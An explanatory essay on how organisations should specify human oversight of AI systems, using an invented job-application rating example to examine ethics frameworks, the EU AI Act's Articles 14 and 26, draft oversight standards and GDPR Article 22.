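# Specifying human oversight of AI systems: who oversees what, when, and with what support

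## What is human oversight, and what must a specification of it settle?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system while it is in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. An organisation assigns this work to particular people, called overseers. Laws, technical standards and codes of ethics call for human oversight in medicine, finance, recruitment and many other fields, usually as a safeguard against errors that developers could not remove. They often do not specify what the overseers should do.

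Take an invented example. A large employer uses an AI system to rate job applications, 1,200 of them a day. The system gets 5% of the ratings wrong, or 60 a day, in the sense that the rating does not match how well the applicant would suit the job. Five reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, and the employer's policy is that "a human reviews the results". The policy may be perfectly true, and it still leaves six questions undecided:

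1. Who reviews? The five might be recruiters who know the jobs, or temporary staff who have never filled one.
2. What do they look at? They could see the rating alone, the rating beside the application, or monthly figures for different groups of applicants. Discrimination against a group may show up only in the figures.
3. When do they look? A review before the rejection letter goes out can prevent harm. A review a month later can at best repair it.
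4. With what authority? A reviewer might be free to change a rating or to halt the system, or might only be able to send a note to someone else.
5. With what support? Support includes training, tools and time. Thirty hours of review spread over 1,200 applications comes to 90 seconds each.
6. How would anyone know that it works? If the reviewers change very few ratings, the system may be good or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

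An oversight specification is a written statement that settles all six. The answers constrain one another. If the reviewers in the invented example check only every fourth application, they have six minutes for each instead of 90 seconds, but about 45 of the day's 60 wrong ratings take effect without review.

Organisations can also benefit from leaving oversight vague. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that where a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have a reason to announce a "human in the loop" without specifying anything further. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, wants organisations to define and document their oversight in every case, although its checklist on human intervention accepts lighter arrangements for low-risk uses (EDPS, 2026).

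### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In this account, oversight is often distributed across an organisation. It requires people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

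Calling oversight "deliberate" excludes errors caught by chance. If a recruiter happens to notice an absurd rating while looking for a phone number, that is useful, but the employer cannot count on it happening again. Somebody has to give people the role, train them for it and fit it into the organisation. The role need not be a separate job, since the same person may use a system and oversee it.

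"Distributed" means that several people, levels or organisations may share the work. The two organisations that nearly always matter are the provider, which develops the AI system or places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. In the invented example, the provider is the software company that sells the rating system, and the deployer is the employer. The provider can build a button for changing a rating, but only the employer can give a reviewer the time and permission to use it. Gaube and colleagues also separate layers of oversight within an organisation and supply a template for documenting them.

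Monitoring means continually checking the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. A cue may be unavailable, or the overseer may miss it or misread it. In one of their worked cases, a system scores recorded job interviews from transcripts. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only the final score, and not the transcription error rate, has no cue that something is wrong.

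Intervention ranges from correcting one output to redesigning the system. An override replaces the system's output with the overseer's own decision, and a stop function halts the system in a safe state. In both cases, the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. For example, a reviewer who can see that a rating is wrong but cannot change it lacks the necessary control.

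The word "effective" matters most because it ties the success of oversight to results rather than to attendance. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly requires oversight to have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Neither definition specifies how much reduction in risk is enough. As Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal working group at the 2025 seminar concluded that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, which legal criteria alone cannot supply. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to make that judgment, or reviewers will have to make it without being told.

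### Three levels of ambition

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from the least to the most demanding.

The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the invented example, the system might pass a scanned application it cannot read to a reviewer. This works only if the system can detect when it has reached its limits and has a mechanism for passing the case on. The EDPS warns against assuming either, since a system may compute that it is highly uncertain and still continue.

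Error detection is harder for people, because the 60 wrong ratings look just like the right ones. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the overseer recognises as wrong. If the reviewers check all 1,200 applications and recognise 45 of the 60 wrong ratings, their detection rate is 75%. The rate leaves out errors in applications that nobody reviewed. Reviewers who check only a quarter of the applications might recognise 12 of the 15 wrong ratings they see, a rate of 80%, while 48 of the day's 60 errors stand.

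The most ambitious goal of oversight is synergy, where people and the system together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, overseers must also leave correct outputs in place. A wrong override changes a correct output, as when a reviewer marks down an applicant whom the system rated accurately. Wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit of catching errors. In the invented example, 1,140 of the 1,200 ratings are correct. If the reviewers correct 45 of the 60 errors but also override 5% of the correct ratings, they remove 45 errors and add 57. This leaves 72 wrong ratings, 12 more than without review.

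Let *d* be the detection rate and *w* the share of correct ratings that reviewers override. Checking every application removes 60*d* errors and adds 1,140*w*, so it reduces the total only if *w* is smaller than *d*/19. With a detection rate of 75%, reviewers must override fewer than about 4% of the correct ratings to remove more errors than they add. A better system is harder for people to improve on. If only 1% of its ratings were wrong, the limit would fall to about 0.8% at the same detection rate. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad. An employer might reasonably think it worse to reject a good applicant than to interview a weak one, and would then tolerate more wrong overrides that lead to interviews than wrong overrides that lead to rejections. For synergy, the combination of reviewers and system must outperform unaided reviewers as well as the system alone.

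### Automation bias, and an older problem

Reviewers may miss errors because they are tired, badly trained, or influenced by the answer the system has already given. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In the invented example, a reviewer who sees "unsuitable" at the top of the screen may read the application for reasons to agree. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. If people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

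Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft flight decks long before today's AI. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the human operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little thought for how to support them. One of these tasks is monitoring, but vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

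Bainbridge's more serious point concerns judgment rather than attention. If a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough, she argued, then deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept is "an impossible task" for a human.

The half-hour limit probably does not apply directly to the invented example, because the reviewers read one application after another and one rating in twenty is wrong, whereas little happens on a quiet control panel. The point about judgment still applies. If the employer bought the system because it rates applicants better than recruiters do, a recruiter's disagreement is weak evidence that the rating is wrong. Review makes more sense where the recruiter knows something that the system does not, or is looking for a definite kind of fault, such as a misread document. This is a reason to settle what reviewers look at before the review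 starts. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), reviewed later accidents involving automation and found Bainbridge's concerns still open. He also counts research on automation bias among the work that her paper influenced.

### Testing, appeals and control

Organisations have other ways of catching an AI system's mistakes, and people can easily count these as oversight. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar whose talk Langer and colleagues summarise, distinguishes decisions about a system's design, human activity while it runs, and human review of an output after someone contests it. The EDPS focuses on the period when the system is running, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

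A provider that tests the invented system on old applications before release can learn that about 5% of its ratings are wrong, but not which 60 will be wrong tomorrow. Training and interface design also come before use, and the seminar's participants classed them as conditions for effective oversight rather than as oversight itself.

Under a right of appeal, a rejected applicant starts the review by asking a person to look at the rating again, and that person may well correct it. But applicants may not know that an AI system was involved, and those it rated too highly have no reason to complain. Appeals will therefore reveal a skewed selection of the errors, however carefully the employer handles them.

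Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's use. They use "oversight" for supervision that happens afterwards or through policy and governance. By these definitions, a reviewer who changes a rating before the letter goes out exercises control, while an appeal is a form of oversight, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above. They concede that the boundary is partly a management decision. For example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as part of the line or as an outside check on it, even though the work is the same. They insist that the organisation state clearly how it supervises the system and to what end, which seems right whichever terms it uses.

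### In, on and over the loop

Three further terms describe how closely people are involved in individual decisions. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, typically by approving it before it takes effect. In the invented example, no rejection would go out until a reviewer had confirmed the rating. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. Rejections would go out automatically while reviewers watched for warnings and pulled out suspect cases. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use the system. The head of recruitment might withdraw it from applications for senior posts.

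The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight, though at least the phrase "in the loop" is older. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses the same three categories in its guidance to companies and cautions that intervening in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" as the third term, for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, and describes the tradeoffs of each arrangement. Approving every decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance. Over-the-loop review can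 handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

"In the loop" is the most popular of these phrases and the least precise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human supplies labels and feedback for training. An employer could truthfully claim a human in the loop in the machine-learning sense even if reviewers' corrections were used only to improve next year's version of its hiring system, which would not protect this year's applicants.

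There is also a dispute about whether a person in the loop oversees anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that oversight is by definition an on-the-loop role. An overseer stands outside the decision process and corrects it when necessary, whereas a person whose approval is a required step helps to make the decision. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who must approve 240 ratings a day would struggle to notice that one group's ratings have been drifting downwards since March. Still, a reviewer who stops a wrong rejection has reduced the risk of harm, which is the purpose of oversight under any definition. Lauber-Rönsberg accordingly lists approval and monitoring side by side, as different kinds of human involvement that can serve the same ends, but an employer that wants the same five people to do both must give them enough time for both.

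## What did the early ethics frameworks ask for, and what did they leave open?

Governments, companies and campaign groups published dozens of statements of AI principles in the late 2010s, and most of them called for human control. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University compared 36 such documents. Human control of technology was a theme in 69% of them, compared with 97% for privacy and 100% for fairness. These calls were often general. Only about a quarter of the documents called for a right to have a human review an automated decision, and such a review begins when someone objects to the decision.

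Public bodies wrote four of the best-known frameworks. The employer in the invented hiring example would get much more guidance from some of these than from others.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, adopted its *AI Principles* in 2019. They covered oversight only briefly, stating that those who develop or operate AI systems should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context. The 2024 revision replaced this phrase with "human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The employer would learn from the revision that somebody must be able to halt the rating system, but not whether that person is a reviewer or the head of recruitment,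 or how many bad ratings justify a halt.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, defines oversight more broadly, to include public scrutiny as well as the work of individuals. It says that responsibility must always lie with a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it works well, but they remain responsible. A human must make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. This rule identifies which decisions need a human, but it is hard to apply to a job rejection. The employer can easily reverse a rejection before it fills the post, but will do so only if someone notices the mistake. Once the post is filled, the rejection is very hard to reverse.

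### Less oversight, more testing

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its guidelines in April 2019. The group named three oversight arrangements, with a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. It also required that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance it must have. The group kept this rule in the glossary of its later checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

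The rule makes sense if oversight, testing and governance all reduce the same risk, so that more of one can make up for less of another. An employer that sent rejections without human review would need to know much more about the system beforehand. It might test the system on its own past applications, separately for each group of applicants, and on difficult inputs such as scanned forms. Stricter governance might require a senior manager to approve every new version and check the error figures each month.

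The group does not specify how much extra testing makes up for a given loss of oversight. It says only that the degree of oversight may vary with the application area and the potential risk, and a text for all sectors probably could not have said more. The answer depends on how good the overseers are. Suppose the invented reviewers catch 45 of the day's 60 wrong ratings and never spoil a correct one. Fifteen errors remain, so an unreviewed system would need an error rate of 1.25% to do as well. If the reviewers also override 2% of the 1,140 correct ratings, about 38 errors remain, and an unreviewed system could match them with an error rate of about 3.2%. Someone also has to act on the test results, by repairing the system or declining to use it, because testing does not lower the error rate by itself.

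Another problem with the rule is that it refers to the oversight people *can* exercise. The group likewise defines human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. Reviewers who approve each rating in two seconds have that capability. Read literally, the rule would let their employer do less testing than an employer that openly runs the system without review, although both would send out the same wrong rejections.

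The 2019 guidelines ended with a trial version of the checklist, which asked organisations who the "human in control" was and what the moments or tools for intervention were. That question came close to asking for an oversight specification. After a pilot phase that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final list without it. Organisations now tick whether a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees the system, and may tick more than one.

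### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) came closer than the other three bodies to a method for choosing a level of oversight. The second edition of its voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes three levels. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision, and the system must give them enough information to judge it, such as the factors it used and their weights. With a human on the loop, which the PDPC calls "human-over-the-loop", a person can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them.

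To choose among them, an organisation places its system in a two-by-two matrix, rating the severity and the probability of harm from a decision as low or high. The PDPC works through only one example, an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. Severity alone determines the answer here, since the probability of a bad recommendation "may be high or low".

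The invented employer would find its own case harder, because severity depends on whose harm it counts, and the PDPC allows for harm to an individual or to an organisation. Losing one good applicant among 1,200 is a small matter for the employer, but it may mean months without work for the applicant. The PDPC's own comparisons suggest that cases like this are difficult to place. The first edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), gave the processing of a bank loan as an example of a decision with less impact than medical diagnosis. The second edition replaces the loan with a product recommendation, which is much easier to place but less like a job application.

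Probability is no easier to judge. Any one rating has a 5% chance of being wrong, which an employer might well call low. If half of the wrong ratings are too low, an applicant has a 2.5% chance of being underrated, but the system will almost certainly underrate somebody today. The PDPC leaves the calculation to each sector and gives no figure that separates low probability from high.

Suppose the employer judges the harm to be severe but unlikely. The framework's worked example assigns no level of oversight to that combination. The PDPC's short summary for businesses, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), places the three levels on a scale from low to high harm, with human-over-the-loop in the middle, so the employer might reasonably choose that level. The employer would then depend on a supervisor to notice that something had gone wrong. The PDPC illustrates this level with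 a driver who changes the route on a navigation system because of congestion. The driver can see the road, but a supervisor of the rating system has no comparable view, because nothing unusual happens on the screen when the system underrates a good applicant.

If the employer decides that the probability is also high, the scale points to a human in the loop. The five reviewers must then approve all 1,200 ratings, with 90 seconds for each, and understand the system's factors and weights as well as the application. Neither axis of the matrix measures whether the reviewers can do this.

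In the second edition of its framework, the PDPC added that organisations might consider the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" for a person to take part. Its example is the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab left humans out of the loop because no one could check so many and because a poor allocation seldom endangers anybody. In hiring, high volume can be a reason to leave humans out while the severity of a wrong decision is a reason to involve them, and the framework has no rule for resolving that conflict. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide prepared with the Singapore authorities, suggests leaving humans out when a system makes "thousands or millions of micro-decisions". An employer with 1,200 ratings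 a day could cite this suggestion, but only if it treated rejecting an applicant as a micro-decision.

The same guide offers what may be a better test, recommending a human in the loop where human judgment can significantly improve the quality of the decision, as with pricing advice on million-dollar commodity bids. An employer applying this test would ask whether reviewers remove more errors than they add. They may not, even when the harm is severe, and in that case the employer needs a better system or no system rather than more approvals. Finding out requires measuring the reviewers' performance, which the guide's advice at this point does not include.

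Organisations that used the framework also considered factors outside its two axes. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting, put a human in the loop partly because mistakes would be costly, but also because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge, which is on neither axis. For adjusting the model, it chose human-over-the-loop because some users would rather miss findings than get false alarms, and others preferred the reverse. One product can thus need different arrangements for different tasks. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop. Both organisations may well have chosen correctly, but the matrix gives an outsider little way to check.

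The PDPC's framework includes a hiring case, but under biased data rather than human involvement. The company pymetrics, which assesses job applicants, tests its models against the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice. If a model selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it must select at least 40 of 100 equally qualified women. The company tests before release and again on real applicants. An overseer could check this ratio every month, whereas the matrix provides no such definite number. Checking it would not reveal the 60 wrong ratings, because a system can misjudge individuals in every group while selecting the groups at similar rates.

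### The six questions

The table compares the texts on the six questions that an oversight specification must settle. "Answers" means an organisation could copy at least part of the answer into its specification. "Mentions" means the text raises the question without settling it. "Omits" means the text contains nothing definite about overseers on that question.

| Question | European Commission guidelines, 2019 | High-Level Expert Group on AI, ALTAI, 2020 | OECD, 2019 and 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 | PDPC, Singapore, 2020 |
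|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Mentions: trial checklist asks who is in control | Mentions: people with specific training | Omits | Mentions: responsibility lies with persons or legal entities | Mentions: "appropriate personnel" |
| What do they look at? | Mentions: single decisions or overall activity | Mentions: the same, and adverse effects | Omits | Omits | Answers for human-in-the-loop: the output with its factors and weights |
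| When do they look? | Mentions: trial checklist asks for the moments | Mentions: every decision cycle, or during operation | 2019 omits; 2024 mentions risk of undue harm | Answers for irreversible and life-and-death decisions: before they are final | Answers in outline: before each decision, or when something unexpected happens |
| With what authority? | Mentions: override, stop, non-use | Mentions: the same | 2019 omits; 2024 mentions override and decommissioning | Answers for the same decisions: the final say | Answers: approve, take over, or none, by level |
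| With what support? | Mentions: knowledge and tools | Mentions: training, procedures against over-reliance | Omits | Omits | Mentions: training, resources, guidance |
| How would anyone know it works? | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Mentions: regular review of the chosen level |

Singapore's column is the fullest, but even its answer to the first question is limited. The PDPC wants organisations to allocate responsibility and train staff, and it describes how the payments company Mastercard sends high-risk AI projects to a council of senior executives. This establishes who approves a project but leaves open who checks its outputs day to day. The answers in the bottom row are the weakest. All the bodies wanted oversight to prevent harm, but none asked organisations to measure how often their overseers recognise a wrong output.

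### Was the detail somebody else's job?

A defender of these texts would reply that they were meant to establish the principle that oversight matters and leave the particulars to legislators, standards bodies and organisations. The PDPC wrote a baseline for organisations of any size in any sector, and notes that harm differs between a hospital that misdiagnoses a patient and a clothing shop that recommends the wrong shirt. Requiring a set number of minutes of review per case would be absurd in the shop and perhaps reckless in the hospital.

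SE-ML, a project on software engineering for machine learning, found that the 2019 European guidelines did not specify actions for the people who build AI systems, and drew up 14 operational practices to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act later made oversight a legal duty. In Principle's commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* traces that duty to the guidelines' respect for human autonomy. Singapore published a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026.

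The defence is convincing about thresholds but less so about ALTAI, which was meant to turn the principles into questions that an organisation could ask itself. The invented employer could fill in the list for an arrangement in which the five reviewers approve every rating without reading it.

The employer can truthfully answer "yes" to all of ALTAI's oversight questions even though its reviewers catch none of the 60 wrong ratings. A human is in the loop, because no letter goes out without a reviewer's click. The reviewers have had specific training in oversight, which consisted of half an hour on how to use the approval screen. There is a stop button, though nobody has pressed it. The employer has a complaints address for detecting and responding to adverse effects, and a notice reminds reviewers to use their own judgment so that they don't over-rely on the system. Ratings with a low confidence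 score go to a senior recruiter, but the system is confident about all 60 wrong ones. ALTAI's question about continuously assessing the quality of outputs sounds more demanding, but its footnote suggests automated checks, such as whether prediction scores are within expected ranges, and a plausible wrong rating passes those.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with its list is trustworthy, and it wants a mixed team, including front-line staff, to use the questions for "thoughtful reflection". A team that did so would probably notice if reviewers were not reading what they reviewed, but such a team also has the least need of a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in legal compliance. Inspectors can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against defined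 standards and thresholds, but they cannot easily use these methods to tell whether human oversight is effective.

Differences between sectors explain why a general text leaves answers open, but not why it leaves out the questions. "Who can intervene, and when?" applies to a hospital as much as to a personnel department, and the expert group included it in the trial list. "Of the wrong outputs your overseers saw last month, how many did they correct?" also applies to both. The answer has to be a number rather than a "yes", and to give it, the employer would first have to find out which ratings were wrong.

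## What do laws and standards now require?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and the others have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment. The list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the invented rating system would be high-risk. Article 14 sets out the oversight that the software company, as the system's provider, must make possible, and Article 26 sets out what the employer must then do. Neither article applies until December 2027, but data protection law already restricts decisions in which no person is really involved.

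### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 has five paragraphs, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives their text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This requirement applies to the product itself. A software company whose screen showed reviewers a rating but never the job application behind it might breach the paragraph, even if the employer using it was conscientious. The paragraph does not define "effectively".

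Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether from intended use or foreseeable misuse. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This aim is narrower than an employer's own. Overrating a weak applicant wastes an interview but seems to threaten no one's rights unless a better applicant loses the place, whereas underrating applicants from one ethnic group clearly threatens their rights. A specification written for Article 14 would therefore give some of the day's 60 wrong ratings more weight than others.

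Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might build in a button for changing a rating and write in its instructions that a trained recruiter should check every rejection. It could also leave nearly everything to the employer, if the measures still suited the risks. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the sale, when it does not know how many reviewers a customer will employ.

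Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do. The table applies them to the invented example.

| Overseers must be able to | The software company might supply | The employer would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Known error rates for each type of application, and a warning when ratings shift | Who reads the warnings, and how often |
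| Remain aware of automation bias | A training module and a reminder on the screen | Whether reviewers in fact rely on the ratings too much |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what "unsuitable" means and what lowered the rating | Whether reviewers have time to read it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button for changing a rating, and a way to withdraw a rejection | Whether reviewers may use them without asking a manager |
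| Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it in a safe state | A stop button that holds back all unsent letters | Who may press it, and on what evidence |

The provider must meet all five only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less. The item on automation bias is the least demanding, because reviewers can know that people tend to defer to machines and still defer, and a provider that had warned them could fairly claim to have met it. The other four, like the definition of human-in-the-loop in the 2019 guidelines, concern what overseers *can* do rather than what they do. Even so, they improve on the early ethics frameworks, because a system that does not let a reviewer see the application or change the rating is now a defective product.

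Paragraph 5 is much more specific. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of overseers or a point by which they must act.

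Requiring the two people to check "separately" can greatly reduce the number of false matches they miss. If each recognises 75% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the pair may do hardly better than one person. The rule also means that more true matches are rejected. Two independent checkers who each wrongly reject 5% of true matches will between them reject nearly 10%. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

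The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A second opinion would seem most valuable in these fields, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. An exception for urgent cases is reasonable, since police may have to act before a second checker is available, but the text does not limit the exception to such cases.

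### The deployer's share

The European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 2, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers more of the six questions than any early framework did, at least in general terms. A temporary worker who has never recruited anyone and cannot change a rating would lack both the competence and the authority required.

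The Act requires "necessary" support but gives no figure or method for deciding whether, for example, five reviewers with 90 seconds for each application have enough. Paragraph 3 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. If the instructions call for a trained recruiter to check every rejection, the employer chooses how many recruiters to assign and how long they spend. The employer may make these choices knowing little about the system's typical errors. The software company knows those errors but doesn't know the staffing.

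Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the system's operation. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody therefore needs the authority to suspend the system, and the five reviewers need a way to reach that person. The employer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. It must also tell applicants that such a system is being used to help make decisions about them, which at least puts them in a position to ask for a review.

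### Later dates and a softer literacy duty

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

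For systems already on the market, the delay may last much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus makes clear that this depends on when the first unit was sold. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its rating system in November 2027 and does not change the design, an employer could buy the same model in 2029 and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. How much this matters depends on how often providers redesign their products and what regulators count as a significant change.

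The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. The original text required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

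Article 26 will set the stricter test for overseers of high-risk systems, requiring them to have the necessary competence and training whatever Article 4 demands of staff in general. Until December 2027, the employer's only training duty under the AI Act is the softened one in Article 4. A short AI course for the five reviewers might satisfy that duty even if none of them learned to recognise a wrong rating.

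### A draft standard and its headings

People will probably look to a technical standard to learn what "effectively" means in practice. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight, among other subjects. If a system complies with such a standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a draft does not create it.

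The draft on oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026. The full text is for sale, but the public table of contents shows which subjects the draft covers, not what it requires on each.

One group of headings ties oversight to risk management, starting with identifying risk scenarios and moving on to a "reaction timeframe". For the invented employer, the natural timeframe would be the time between a rating and the resulting letter. If the system sends rejections immediately, reviewers cannot prevent them. A separate clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, a possibility that Article 14 does not mention. Further clauses cover "overload and conflict" and the review of oversight assignments. Overload is a real concern when each reviewer handles 240 applications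 a day.

DIN's contents list then divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the hiring example, these seem to mean a monthly check of past ratings, a reviewer called in when the system flags an application, and a supervisor who watches the ratings as they come out. The categories do not match the older trio of in the loop, on the loop and in command. No heading among them mentions approving each decision before it takes effect, which is how most people picture oversight. Approval may fall under one of the three, but it is unclear from the headings which one.

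The draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, which together fill less than a page. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a testing requirement would go beyond the Act's text. The headings don't show whether a provider would have to observe real overseers at work or could do something easier, which is the most important detail here.

Four more clauses set functional requirements for intervention, under the headings "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition". Article 14 mentions these functions together, but each is a separate piece of software. In the ordinary sense of the words, disregarding a rating means deciding without it, while reversing it means undoing what it has already caused, such as by withdrawing a rejection letter. A stop function that reached a safe state would leave no applicant half processed. A product could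 easily let reviewers disregard or override a rating but lack the other two functions.

Other headings, including "limitations on residual risk", cover measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. That heading may mean that a provider cannot pass on unlimited risk by telling the deployer to be careful. However, the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, describes the document as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an employer is unlikely to find a staffing level in it.

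The public enquiry on the draft standard prEN 18229-3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The next step may be quick, because CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry under an exceptional measure for AI standards, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do this for prEN 18229-3, comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version, and the first edition could keep faults that commenters had already pointed out.

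A second document, ISO/IEC 42105, is being developed internationally. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers how organisations of every type can control and monitor AI systems at every stage of a system's life. It may therefore be more useful to the employer than a text written mainly for providers. The draft's twelve-week ballot began on 24 November 2025. In July 2026 a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed both oversight documents as under development. The European standard on quality management had been published by then. Following ISO/IEC 42105 would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity.

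### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises such decisions lays down its own safeguards.

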